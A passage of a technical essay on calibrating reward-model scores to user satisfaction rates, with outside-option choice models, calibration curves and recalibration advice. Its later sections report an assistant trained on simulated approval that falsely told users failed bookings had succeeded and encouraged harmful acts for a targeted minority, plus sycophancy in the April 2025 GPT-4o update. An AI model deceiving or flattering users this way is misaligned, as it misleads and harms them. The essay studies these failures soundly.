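Sun and colleagues also tried a simpler loss, but it doesn't fix the level of the scores without an absolute judgement. They trained an ordinary classifier to predict, from one response at a time, whether that response had won its comparison. With same-prompt pairs, every pair has one winner and one loser, so the predictions for every prompt centre on 50%. In the miles and refund example, both A responses would get 73% and both B responses 27%. With random cross-prompt pairs, the classifier predicts the chance of beating a random response from the pool. That puts all prompts on one scale, but a response's predicted chance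 would fall if the rest of the pool improved.

The best evidence that people can make such comparisons comes from video. Zerman, Hulusic and colleagues (2018), in *The Relation Between MOS and Pairwise Comparisons*, used five scenes, each compressed in several ways. When viewers compared only versions of the same scene, the scores followed the ratings closely within each scene, but the relationship differed between scenes. They then asked 15 people to compare different scenes at the same level of compression. Adding these answers brought the scenes onto a common scale and narrowed the confidence intervals.

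The viewers only had to judge which video had better quality in terms of compression artefacts. The eight people who compared captions of different images for Minni and colleagues also had one clear criterion, and they agreed well. Asking whether a unit conversion is better than a poem gives raters no such criterion. It would be better to ask which user was more likely to get what they needed. The rater then has to judge each response against its own prompt and compare the two judgements. A general tendency to be strict would cancel out, but being stricter about facts than about poems would not. If raters have to decide how well each response met its user's needs anyway, the developer might as well ask for those judgements directly.

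### Letting raters reject every response

Rho and Lee collect part of that judgement through an outside option, which lets a rater reject every response. Their method adapts a model that the economist Daniel McFadden developed for choices such as how to travel to work, where a person may also be able to stay at home.

Each response $i$ has an underlying value $u_i$, and rejecting everything has a value $C(x)$, which is the standard that a response to this prompt has to meet. The rater perceives each value with some random error and picks the option that seems best. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the chance of choosing response $i$ is

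$$P_i = \frac{e^{u_i}}{e^{C(x)} + \sum_j e^{u_j}}.$$

Now define the reward score as $R_i = u_i - C(x)$ and divide the top and bottom by $e^{C(x)}$:

$$P_i = \frac{e^{R_i}}{1+\sum_j e^{R_j}}, \qquad P_{\text{reject}} = \frac{1}{1+\sum_j e^{R_j}}.$$

Dividing the first probability by the second leaves $e^{R_i}$, so

$$R_i = \ln\frac{P_i}{P_{\text{reject}}}.$$

The score $R$ is the log-odds of choosing the response over rejecting all the responses. It is positive if raters choose the response more often than they reject them all. Since $C(x)$ can differ between prompts, a score of 0 can represent a high standard for a medical question and a lower one for a birthday poem. The reward model learns $R$ directly, without a separate estimate of $C(x)$.

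For example, suppose two responses score 1.2 and −0.5. The table shows the predicted choices for these scores and for scores that are 1 point higher:

| | A = 1.2, B = −0.5 | A = 2.2, B = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose A | 67% | 77% |
| Choose B | 12% | 14% |
| Reject both | 20% | 9% |
| Prefer A in a forced choice | 85% | 85% |

A forced choice can't distinguish between the two columns, but the rejection rate can. Training uses the negative logarithm of the probability of whatever the rater did:

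$$-R_{\text{chosen}} + \ln\Big(1+\sum_j e^{R_j}\Big),$$

with $R_{\text{chosen}} = 0$ if the rater rejected everything. A rejection adds 1.59 to the loss with the first pair of scores and 2.46 with the second. Raising every score for a prompt therefore has a cost whenever raters reject its responses, which is how the data determine $c(x)$.

If the rater sees only one response, the formula becomes

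$$P_{\text{accept}} = \frac{e^{R}}{1+e^{R}} = \sigma(R),$$

which is ordinary logistic regression on accept/reject ratings. The level comes from an absolute judgement, so the problems of ratings come back with it. If a panel's standard rises by 1 point, the first pair of scores becomes 0.2 and −1.5. Raters then reject both responses 41% of the time instead of 20%, although 85% would still prefer A. A developer who uses an outside option therefore needs the same unmarked reference responses and overlapping assignments as one who uses a five-point scale.

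### Where the choice model can go wrong

Independent errors are a strong assumption when both responses come from the same model. Suppose raters accept a certain response 77% of the time when they see it alone, which gives it a score of 1.2. If they instead see two almost identical copies, anyone who rejects one will reject the other, so the rejection rate stays at 23%. With independent errors, the second copy would have its own chance of being chosen, and the rate would drop to 13%. To match the observed 23%, training lowers both scores to 0.5, which implies an acceptance rate of only 62% for the response when shown alone. The zero point therefore depends on how many responses raters see and how similar they are. Rho and Lee consider the assumption tolerable for their purpose and say that tasks with correlated alternatives need a richer model.

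A single score also has to fit both the comparisons and the rejections. In the example of the two correct answers, 95% of raters prefer the clean one to the one with a glaring typo. If raters also accept the clean answer 95% of the time, it scores 2.9, and the typo answer has to score about 0 to match the preference. But a score of 0 implies that raters reject the typo answer half the time, when nearly all of them would accept it. A reward model with separate outputs for preference and acceptance could represent both facts.

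Rejections also have to be reasonably common. With 1,000 judgements of single responses and a rejection rate of 20%, the average log-odds has a standard error of 0.08. If the rate falls to 1%, there are only about ten rejections and the standard error rises to 0.32. Rho and Lee suggest that ordinary comparisons may be enough when raters accept nearly everything. They advise against adding extra rejected examples to the training data, because that shifts the zero point, as adding hearts did for Meta.

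Some developers may already have data of this kind. For example, Wang and colleagues let annotators declare neither response valid, but used those answers only to decide which samples to discard, as Rho and Lee point out.

### What Rho and Lee's experiment found

In their experiment, Rho and Lee trained a very small language model, Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters, to write positive film reviews. They then gave it the openings of negative reviews, and it wrote two continuations of each. A sentiment classifier scored the continuations from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive), and the outside option always scored 0. Rho and Lee added a random error to each of the three scores and recorded the option with the highest total as the rater's choice. They trained the reward model on 10,000 of these choices.

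They then used the reward model to decide when to stop generating drafts. The system writes 16 drafts and checks whether the best one passes a threshold. If it doesn't, the system writes another 16 and checks the best of all 32.

To speed up generation, Rho and Lee set the threshold at 0. The average time fell from 7.98 to 6.16 seconds, or by nearly 23%, compared with always writing 32 drafts. To prevent bad responses from getting through, they used higher thresholds, which increased with the number of drafts. The more drafts a system generates, the more likely it is that one of them gets a high score by luck. If 97% of responses to difficult prompts score below 0, for example, the best of 16 will score above 0 about 39% of the time. Rho and Lee chose each threshold so that this chance stays at the 3% that applies to a single draft. These are the results:

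| | Always 32 drafts | Higher thresholds | Threshold of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable responses that passed | 210 | 63 | 225 |
| Acceptable responses that failed | 74 | 548 | 73 |
| Share of unacceptable responses that passed | 54.1% | 15.8% | 54.0% |
| Share of acceptable responses that passed | 95.4% | 65.7% | 95.4% |

The higher thresholds cut false acceptances by 70%. They also rejected 474 more acceptable responses, about three for each false acceptance they prevented. A customer-service team might accept that tradeoff if human agents can handle the extra questions. With a threshold of 0, the same two-step procedure let through slightly more unacceptable responses than the baseline, so the reduction came from the thresholds and not from generating drafts in batches.

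At a threshold of 0, more than half of the unacceptable responses still passed. That is a poor result for a method meant to make 0 the boundary of acceptability, though picking the highest-scoring of many drafts favours responses that the reward model overrates. The labels were also very noisy. Even a response with a sentiment score of 1 would have lost to the outside option 27% of the time if it had been the only response.

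In other ways the test was easy. The simulated raters followed the model's assumptions exactly and judged a single quality. They also applied the same standard to every prompt, because the outside option always scored 0. The experiment therefore didn't test whether a reward model can learn that people expect more from some answers than from others, which is the main reason for giving each prompt its own $C(x)$. Rho and Lee also didn't include a reward model trained on ordinary comparisons with a cut-off fitted to a few labelled responses, so it is unclear how much the outside option adds to that cheaper approach.

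### Raters who never reject anything

Health economists have used an outside option with real people, and their results give reason for caution. To compare treatments that extend life with treatments that improve it, they need a scale on which 1 is full health and 0 is being dead. Choices between two states of health give only relative values, so some surveys include immediate death as an alternative.

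*Rescaling quality of life values from discrete choice experiments* (Flynn, Louviere and colleagues, 2008) examined a survey of people aged 65 and over. Some people consider life always worth living and would never choose death. The choice model can give death a probability of zero only if the gap between death and every other state is infinite, so these respondents can't be placed on the scale. At least 14% of respondents clearly violated the model's assumptions, and only 26% clearly satisfied them. When the researchers varied the share of people who never chose death, the estimated values of some poor states moved from better than death to worse than death.

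Something similar could happen with raters of AI responses. Suppose half of a panel rejects a response containing an invented refund date 90% of the time, while the other half never rejects anything. The overall rejection rate is 45%, which gives the response a score of 0.2, so it passes a cut-off at zero. The 55% acceptance rate describes this panel correctly, but it is a useful estimate of users' satisfaction only if the same share of users accept everything.

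The share of people who never reject anything also depends on what they are shown. Rowen, Brazier and Van Hout (2014), in *A Comparison of Methods for Converting DCE Values*, note that 15% of respondents in a British study of one health questionnaire regarded no state as worse than death, compared with 66% for another questionnaire. Including some clearly unacceptable responses among those being rated would help a developer distinguish raters who never reject anything from raters who haven't seen anything bad enough to reject.

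Asking about preference and acceptability separately gives more information than offering an outside option. In *Dealing with the health state 'dead' when using discrete choice experiments*, 400 people in Barcelona had to choose between two states of health, then said whether each was worse than being dead. Leaving out the people who never called a state worse than being dead changed the results only slightly, which suggests that the problem Flynn and colleagues described isn't always severe. Anchoring the same choices with a different kind of question changed the results more.

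For AI responses, this would mean asking which response is better and then whether each would have been good enough. With an outside option, where the rater chooses A, B or neither, a rater who chooses neither doesn't reveal which was better, and one who chooses A doesn't reveal whether B was acceptable. Raters give both pieces of information when the questions are separate, and the second question requires no extra reading.

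Market researchers use a shorter version called anchored best-worst scaling. A respondent sees several product features, picks the most and least important, then says whether all, some or none of them matter enough to affect a purchase. "All" puts every feature in the set above the zero point, "none" puts every one below it, and "some" puts the best above and the worst below. A rater who has ranked four drafts could similarly say whether all, some or none were good enough for the task. Lenient raters will say "all" more often, so the zero point still depends on how strict the rater is.

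### Anchoring comparisons with a few ratings

The absolute judgements don't have to come from the same people as the comparisons, or cover all the same items. Rowen and colleagues compared ways of anchoring choices between descriptions of asthma. In a postal survey, 263 people chose between pairs of descriptions, and in interviews, 307 people made time trade-offs. In a time trade-off, a person says how many years in full health would be as good as ten years in the described state. An answer of seven years gives the state a value of 0.7.

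The researchers measured how far each method's values were from the average trade-off values of 99 states, which ranged from 0.39 to 0.94:

| Source of the anchor | Average error |
|---|---|
| Immediate death as an option in the choices | 0.093 |
| Trade-off value of the worst state | 0.075 |
| Line fitted to trade-off values of 10 states | 0.057 |
| Line fitted to trade-off values of 99 states | 0.054 |
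| Joint model of choices and trade-offs, 10 states | 0.062 |
| Joint model of choices and trade-offs, 99 states | 0.052 |

The comparison favours methods that use trade-off data, since it also judges them against trade-off data. Including death as an option was the only method that used none. Rowen and colleagues say that the field has no agreed gold standard. The more useful result is that using ten states worked almost as well as using 99. *Transforming discrete choice experiment latent scale values for EQ-5D-3L* (Webb, O'Dwyer and colleagues, 2020) used even fewer anchors, asking participants to rate only three states, including being dead.

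Ten ratings were enough for the asthma descriptions because all the descriptions used the same five attributes, so one set of values covered them all and only the zero and the unit were missing. For a reward model that scores AI responses, ten ratings could fix the scale only if cross-prompt comparisons had already linked the prompts. Otherwise the ratings have to cover many different prompts, so that the network can learn how the level of the scores varies between prompts.

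Image-quality researchers use joint models to combine datasets. Each picture $i$ has one underlying quality $q_i$. Comparisons depend on the difference $q_i - q_j$, and the rating from person $k$ is

$$h_{ik} = a\,q_i + b + \text{noise}.$$

Fitting both kinds of data together finds the qualities that best explain all the answers. *Consolidated Dataset and Metrics for High-Dynamic-Range Image Quality* (2020) estimates $a$, $b$ and the amount of noise separately for each dataset, because one experiment may use a scale from 1 to 5 and another 0 to 100.

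Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues point out that ratings can replace time-consuming comparisons between different pictures. They can do this because $a$ and $b$ are the same for every picture in a dataset. The same reasoning applies to a reward model if one panel rates at least one response to each prompt. Raising all the scores for the refund prompt would make its predicted ratings too high, so the ratings constrain $c(x)$.

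One constant remains undetermined, because adding 1 to every $q_i$ and subtracting $a$ from $b$ changes nothing. The developer fixes it by choosing a point on the rating scale as zero. If $a = 0.8$, $b = 3.4$ and a rating of 3 means the response was just acceptable, the zero point is at $q = (3 - 3.4)/0.8 = -0.5$. This method is more flexible than training a single score on both squared error and comparisons, because the ratings and preferences can have different units. But the same value of $b$ has to hold for the whole panel, so a second panel, or the same panel six months later, needs its own $b$ and some shared responses to connect it to the first.

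Not every response needs both kinds of judgement. *Towards Standardized Light Field Quality Assessment* (2026) had people rate each distorted image from 0 to −3 against the original, then used comparisons only for pairs that the ratings had left unclear. An AI developer could have raters score every response once and compare only those that answer the same prompt and have the same rating. This puts the extra effort where a coarse scale loses information. The drawback is that the comparisons can't correct a mistaken rating. If a careless rater gives the invented refund date a 5 and the honest answer a 3, nobody compares the two.

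## Mapping reward scores to a satisfaction rate and testing the map

A developer can calibrate an existing reward model without retraining it by collecting satisfaction labels for a sample of responses and fitting a curve from the reward score to the share of users who were satisfied. This post-hoc calibration can give a level and a zero point even to scores learned purely from comparisons. But the curve describes the prompts, users and responses in the sample, and it may be inaccurate when any of these change.

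### Fitting the curve

1. Draw responses at random from real traffic, and record the reward score, prompt type and date of each.
2. Ask the users who received them whether the response did what they needed. If that only becomes clear later, as with the refund date, ask again later.
3. Set aside a fifth of the prompts for testing, along with everything from the latest month. Split by prompt, because responses to the same prompt share $c(x)$.
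4. Fit a curve to the remaining data.
5. Resample the prompts with replacement a few thousand times, refit the curve each time, and use the middle 95% of the results as an interval.
6. Compare the predicted and actual satisfaction rates on the data set aside.

The simplest curve is logistic:

$$P(\text{satisfied} \mid r) = \sigma(a + b\,r).$$

If $a = -0.9$ and $b = 1$, a response that scores 2.0 satisfies 75% of users. The zero point is a score of 0.9, where satisfaction and dissatisfaction are equally likely.

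Isotonic regression does not assume a fixed shape for the curve and requires only that it never falls as the score rises. Suppose four groups of 100 responses, in order of score, have satisfaction rates of 50%, 70%, 64% and 80%. The 70% and 64% are in the wrong order, so the method merges those two groups and gives both 67%. Isotonic regression needs more labels than fitting a fixed shape does. With 100 labels near a given score and a rate of 75%, the 95% interval runs from roughly 66% to 83%.

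A developer can safely label extra responses from part of the score range, because this only makes the curve more precise there. The overall satisfaction rate then needs weights to undo the oversampling. But adding extra satisfied responses raises the whole curve, as the extra hearts did in Meta's data.

### One curve for two kinds of prompt

Suppose half the responses scoring 2.0 answer recipe requests and satisfy 90% of users, while the other half answer refund questions and satisfy 60%. A curve fitted to both groups together gives 75% for each. That is correct on average, so a test on the same mix finds no error. If answers to refund questions grow to 80% of the responses with this score, the true rate falls to $0.2 \times 90\% + 0.8 \times 60\% = 66\%$, but the curve still gives 75%.

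The pooled curve also leads to bad decisions even while the mix of prompt types stays the same. Suppose the developer wants to show only responses with at least a 75% chance of satisfying the user. If each prompt type has its own logistic curve with $b = 1$, the right cut-off is 0.9 for recipes and 2.7 for refund questions. A shared cut-off of 2.0 withholds many good recipes and lets through refund answers that satisfy only 60% of users.

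Giving each prompt type its own value of $a$ fixes this example by removing the average difference between types, but $c(x)$ can still vary within a type. For example, the assistant may know the refund policies of large shops but invent those of small ones. Splitting the types further requires more labels, and 50 types with 200 labels each would already require 10,000. For rare types, a mixed model that pulls each type's $a$ towards the average is a reasonable compromise.

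### Stretching a small number of labels

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested this kind of calibration on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous models. Five versions of an assistant answered every prompt. GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, scored each response cheaply, and GPT-5 rated the response's quality from 0 to 1 at about 16 times the cost. The researchers used part of the data to fit a curve that predicts the GPT-5 score from the GPT-4.1-nano score, then used the curve to estimate each version's average quality.

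Calibration reduced the typical error in those averages from 0.083 to 0.023. It improved the ranking of the five versions much less, raising the share of pairs in the right order from 90.9% to 91.8%. Adding response length to the curve raised this share to 94.4%, probably because the cheap judge favoured long answers, but also increased the error slightly, to 0.026. A developer who needs accurate averages should therefore test whether an extra variable reduces the error before including it.

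The experiment also shows how easily such estimates can look more certain than they are. The 95% intervals based on raw scores never contained the true average. Intervals that treated the fitted curve as exact contained it 15% to 52% of the time. The researchers got close to 95% by refitting the curve in every resample and adding a correction:

$$\hat q = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(r_i) + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j \in \text{labelled}} \big(y_j - f^{(-j)}(r_j)\big).$$

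Here $f$ is the curve, $n$ is the number of scored responses, $m$ is the number with labels, $y_j$ is a label, and $f^{(-j)}$ is a curve fitted without the part of the data containing response $j$. Suppose the curve predicts an average satisfaction rate of 78% over 10,000 responses. If the actual rate among the 500 labelled responses is 2 points below the average prediction of the curves $f^{(-j)}$, the estimate is 76%.

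The same difference between labels and predictions shows whether an old curve works for a new assistant. Landesberg and Narayan recommend collecting about 50 to 200 labels for each version and testing whether the average difference is zero. Their curve, which came from one version of Llama 3.3, passed the test for a rerun of that version, the same model with different instructions, and a larger Llama model. It failed for a version that gave deliberately confusing answers, whose quality it overestimated by 0.31. In such cases, they advise either recalibrating or refusing to report a level.

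These results don't show that the method predicts user satisfaction. GPT-5 supplied the labels, and two OpenAI models may share preferences that users don't have. The only version that failed in the main experiment was designed to be bad, which is easier to detect than a subtle change in style. In a smaller, more realistic experiment on code, GPT-4o-mini judged its own programs, and the calibrated estimate was 0.065 too high.

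A random sample matters even if the developer knows every prompt type. Landesberg and Narayan compared their method with an older one that uses only whether a score passes a threshold. Suppose 80% of satisfactory responses and 40% of unsatisfactory ones pass. If 60% of all responses pass, then 50% must be satisfactory. If 62% pass, the estimate rises to 55%, so a 2-point error in the pass rate causes a 5-point error in the estimate. In their test on preference data, the threshold method's intervals were about nine times as wide as the calibrated curve's.

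But the threshold method was more reliable when the calibration sample contained the wrong share of positive labels. The true share was about 51%. The curve's estimate was 14 points too low when the sample had 30% positive labels and 14 points too high when it had 70%. The threshold method's average error stayed below 1 point. A developer who can label only volunteers' responses may therefore prefer the threshold method, if volunteers' satisfactory responses pass the threshold as often as other users' satisfactory responses, and the same holds for unsatisfactory ones.

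### What each test can detect

The tests that developers usually report can't replace a test against satisfaction labels. This table shows what happens to four tests if the scores or the users change and the developer keeps the old satisfaction curve:

| Change | Pairwise accuracy | Pairwise calibration error | Area under the curve, across prompts | Satisfaction calibration error by prompt type |
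|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 3 to every score | Same | Same | Same | Worse |
| Double every score | Same | Worse | Same | Worse |
| Add 3 to scores for refund questions only | Same | Same | Changes | Worse |
| Users become stricter about every response | Same | Same | Little change | Worse |

The table is for a reward model that was well calibrated before the change. Refitting the satisfaction curve restores calibration in every row, as long as refund questions have their own value of $a$.

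To measure either kind of calibration error, developers usually sort predictions into groups of similar probability. *RewardUQ* (2026), a study of uncertainty in reward models, gives the standard formula for pairwise predictions:

$$\text{ECE} \approx \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{observed rate in } B_m - \text{average prediction in } B_m\big|,$$

where $B_m$ is one of the $M$ groups and $n$ is the total number of predictions. For satisfaction calibration, the observed rate is the share of satisfied users.

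Even a perfect curve will usually show some of this error in a finite sample. If each group has 100 labels and a true satisfaction rate of 75%, the average error will be about 3.5 points. Splitting the data by type and month makes the groups smaller, which increases the error even if the curve is just as accurate. A developer who splits the data this way should compare the measured errors with the error expected from chance.

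Grouping can also hide errors that cancel. *Calibrated Preference Learning* gives the example of two weather forecasts that each put the chance of rain at 30%, when it rains 20% of the time after one and 40% after the other. If both occur equally often, a test that groups them shows no error. The pooled curve for recipes and refund questions passes its test for the same reason.

Among the reward models in that study, the link between calibration and accuracy was weakest for maths and for following precise instructions. The researchers suggest that a small mistake can ruin an answer there, so a model's confidence is a less reliable guide to correctness. They also prove that a model can be calibrated for the best of several responses without being calibrated for pairs, and vice versa, so each needs its own test.

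The area under the curve (how often a satisfactory response outscores an unsatisfactory one, counting ties as half) may be high only because easy prompts get higher scores, as could have happened in *WildReward*'s test. Suppose half of traffic is recipe requests, where 90% of users are satisfied, and half is refund questions, where 60% are. If every recipe response scores 3 and every refund response scores 1, the area is 70%, even though any two responses to the same prompt get the same score. Calculating the area separately for each prompt type removes the effect of these differences between types.

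### Picking the best of several drafts

Suppose the assistant writes $N$ independent drafts and shows the one with the highest reward score. For a single prompt, this doesn't change the relation between score and satisfaction. The choice depends only on the scores, so among drafts that score 2.0, satisfactory ones are no more or less likely to be chosen than unsatisfactory ones. If drafts with this score satisfied 75% of users before selection, those shown after selection also satisfy 75%.

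The scores that users' responses receive do change. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, describe picking the best draft as a reweighting. If a share $U$ of drafts for the prompt score no higher than a given draft, selection multiplies that draft's probability by $N U^{N-1}$ (ignoring ties). With 16 drafts, half of the responses shown to users come from the top 4.2% of the original range:

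| Drafts | Half of the selected responses come from | Labels in that range, out of 1,000 random ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The top 50% | 500 |
| 4 | The top 16% | 159 |
| 16 | The top 4.2% | 42 |
| 64 | The top 1.1% | 11 |

A curve based on 1,000 labels can therefore be precise for typical drafts but very uncertain for the ones users see. Above the highest labelled score, an isotonic curve stays flat and a logistic curve keeps rising towards 100%, but no labels there support either shape. The developer should label responses from the selected range before relying on the curve there.

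Selection can also make a curve inaccurate when it covers several kinds of prompt. In the earlier example, half of the responses that score 2.0 are recipes and half are refund answers. Suppose 2.0 is an average score for a recipe but better than 90% of refund answers. With four drafts, the weight is $4 \times 0.5^3 = 0.5$ for the recipes and $4 \times 0.9^3 = 2.9$ for the refund answers. Refund answers now make up 85% of the selected responses with this score, and the satisfaction rate drops from 75% to 64%. The satisfaction rate within each type is unchanged, but fewer of the selected responses at this score are recipes because the system usually picks a higher-scoring recipe.

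If a flaw is common among high-scoring drafts, picking the highest-scoring draft makes the flaw more common in the responses users see. Suppose 20% of all drafts agree with a user's false belief, but 40% of those in the top tenth of scores do. Assume also that the rate is constant within the top tenth and within the rest. With 16 drafts to pick from, 81% of the selected responses come from the top tenth, and the share that agree rises to about 36%. If users dislike this, satisfaction could fall at the highest scores. An isotonic curve can't show such a fall, so it helps to plot the labels too.

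### Training on the score

In theory, reinforcement learning also reweights responses, by a factor $\exp(r/\beta)$ that depends only on the score. For any one prompt, responses that score 2.0 would therefore satisfy users as often as before.

Real training doesn't follow this formula exactly. A network uses the same weights for every response, so an update that raises the probability of one high-scoring answer also makes other answers more like it in style. Training may also produce responses that the original assistant would almost never have written, and the developer has no labels for those.

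Suppose flattery adds 1 point to the reward score but makes nobody more satisfied. Before training, no response is flattering, and a score of 2.0 corresponds to a 75% satisfaction rate. After training, every response is flattering, so a response scoring 2.0 is as good as one that scored 1.0 before training. With $b = 1$, its satisfaction rate is 52%. The average reward score may have risen throughout training, and the old curve would convert this into a rising predicted satisfaction rate.

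A test after light training may not show what stronger training will do. Shapira and colleagues studied sycophancy, meaning here agreement with a user's false belief. They show that weak optimisation for a single prompt increases sycophancy if agreeing responses score higher on average than corrections. Under stronger optimisation, a few agreeing responses with extreme scores can outweigh the average.

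For example, suppose 80% of the original responses correct the user and score 1. The other 20% agree with the user, and of every 100 of these, 99 score 0 and one scores 10. Agreeing responses average only 0.1, so weak training with $\beta = 10$ lowers their share from 20% to 19%. Stronger training with $\beta = 2$ raises their share to 27%, almost entirely because of the rare response that scores 10. The effect also depends on how uncertain the assistant was at the start. If it nearly always corrected this false belief, there would be few agreeing responses to amplify.

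### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI published two accounts of an update that pleased users in tests but then had to be withdrawn. On 24 April 2025 it began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and it finished the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had realised something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

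The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes, such as better use of memory and fresher data, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI published no figures separating their effects, so the episode doesn't show that the votes alone caused the problem.

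Before launch, standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released it because of the positive user data. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

Better calibration against the same users' immediate reactions probably wouldn't have prevented the mistake. If people liked the responses when they read them, a curve predicting that reaction would have passed its test. Adding comparisons wasn't an obvious remedy either, because OpenAI's A/B tests already use side-by-side preferences and usage patterns as well as thumbs. The missing information was about what happened later or about behaviour that users did not report as a fault. In its earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term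 feedback and planned to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. It also promised to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good.

### Training on simulated users' approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had already reported more extreme failures in simulation. The researchers repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, on conversations that simulated users had marked as especially good or bad. The users asked for emotional support, help with bookings, advice on risky choices or views on politics.

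Approval ratings rose during training, and so did harmful behaviour. The model encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, because those simulated users approved of encouragement. In the booking conversations, the booking tool always failed, but users couldn't see this and disliked being told, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. A satisfaction label collected at that moment would be positive, but it would not be if it were collected after the user discovered at the airport that they had no booking.

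Harm to a small group can leave an average almost unchanged. In one experiment, 2% of the users seeking emotional support rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and behaved normally with everyone else. An audit of 200 randomly chosen users would include about four of them. Even if the curve overestimated their eventual satisfaction by 50 points, the average error would be 1 point, far too small to detect with 200 labels. The developer has to look for such groups directly, for instance by reading conversations in which someone seems unusually dependent on the assistant.

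Scores on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often barely changed after training, so the benchmarks couldn't reliably detect the harm. Mixing in safety data improved some benchmark results but did little to reduce harmful encouragement, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Removing conversations that another model judged harmful worked somewhat better. But in the booking conversations, the trained model stopped lying and began talking users out of booking.

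Language models played all the users, and the researchers chose settings where they expected trouble, so these results can't be used to estimate how often it happens in real products. In Meta's live test, training a chatbot on real users' hearts led it to end conversations too early. That failure was much milder, but it lends some support to the results because it shows that approval can reward an unwanted habit outside a simulation.

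### Comparisons reward agreement too

Comparisons, like approval ratings, can favor responses that agree with the user. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a public set of comparisons collected by Anthropic, using 23 features such as truthfulness and assertiveness. They used these features to predict which response people had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors, though no single feature changed the probability that a response was preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. People also tended to prefer truthful responses.

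The researchers also tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. For 266 common misconceptions, they compared its scores for a persuasive response that agreed with the user and for two kinds of truthful response. The agreeing response scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that also explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the agreeing response, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing response still won 45% of the time. The test was demanding because each agreeing response was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts.

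People usually preferred the corrections with explanations too, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. They didn't hold the false belief themselves, so flattery can't explain their mistakes. Without internet access, they had to judge from the text alone, and they sometimes preferred a persuasive falsehood.

Optimising for this reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Picking the best of up to 32 drafts made the assistant less likely to adopt users' wrong answers and repeat their mistakes. But during reinforcement learning, it became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to praise work that users said they liked. As in the calculation with $\beta$, the result depends on which responses are available and how training changes their probabilities.

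Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreement is often the right response, because users are often right. They used a language model to judge both how strongly each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The table shows how often the preferred response was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points:

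| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Excluding ties, the preferred response was the more agreeable one 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% in Community Alignment, a dataset designed to study differences in values across five countries. The preference for agreement is modest overall, and in HH-RLHF it was much stronger for valid factual claims than for invalid moral ones. The +23.4 in Chatbot Arena is more worrying because the voters are the users themselves, and they tended to prefer agreement even when their moral or interpersonal claim was wrong. The three datasets also contain different prompts and responses, so we can't attribute the contrast entirely to who was judging.

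Absolute ratings also reward flattery. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments, one with hypothetical situations and one with live conversations. In both, participants rated the quality of sycophantic responses 9% higher on average and trusted the sycophantic model more. This figure isn't comparable with the percentages from preference data, so it is unclear which format rewards flattery more. Developers can guard against this in either format by giving raters a way to check claims and by testing separately on prompts where the user is wrong.

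### When to recalibrate

The curve needs a new check whenever something changes the responses, the users' questions or their standards:

- **A new reward model.** Its scores may have a different level and unit, so the old curve no longer applies. Fit a new one.
- **A new version of the assistant.** Collect fresh labels from that version. If it trained on the reward score, don't pool them with old labels unless the two sets agree at each part of the score range.
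- **More drafts per prompt.** Label the selected responses, particularly those above the old range.
- **A new feature or a new group of users.** Check each prompt type separately. Memory deserves particular attention: across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that adding a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points.
- **The passage of time.** Users' expectations can rise even if the product stays the same, so take a small random sample every month.

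A small sample can reveal only large shifts in the satisfaction rate. If the true rate is around 75%, a check has an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 17 points with 50 labels, 9 points with 200, and 5 points with about 590. Frequent checks also produce false alarms. With ten prompt types tested monthly at the usual 5% level, a developer should expect about six a year even if nothing changes, so it makes sense to confirm a surprising result with a second sample before refitting.

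The pattern of errors shows what to refit. If the log-odds are off by the same amount at every score and for every prompt type, a new value of $a$ is enough. If errors appear only at high scores, the shape of the curve has changed, and the developer needs more labels in that range. If errors appear in only one prompt type, that type needs its own curve. Until the developer has those labels, it shouldn't report a satisfaction rate, but it can still use the score to rank responses to the same prompt if comparisons show that the ranking works.

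The developer should also ask some of each month's users the satisfaction question again after they have had time to act on the model's answer. If immediate satisfaction rises after an update while later satisfaction falls, the developer should reconsider the update and refit the curve to the later ratings, because refitting it to the immediate ratings would make it better at predicting the wrong outcome.
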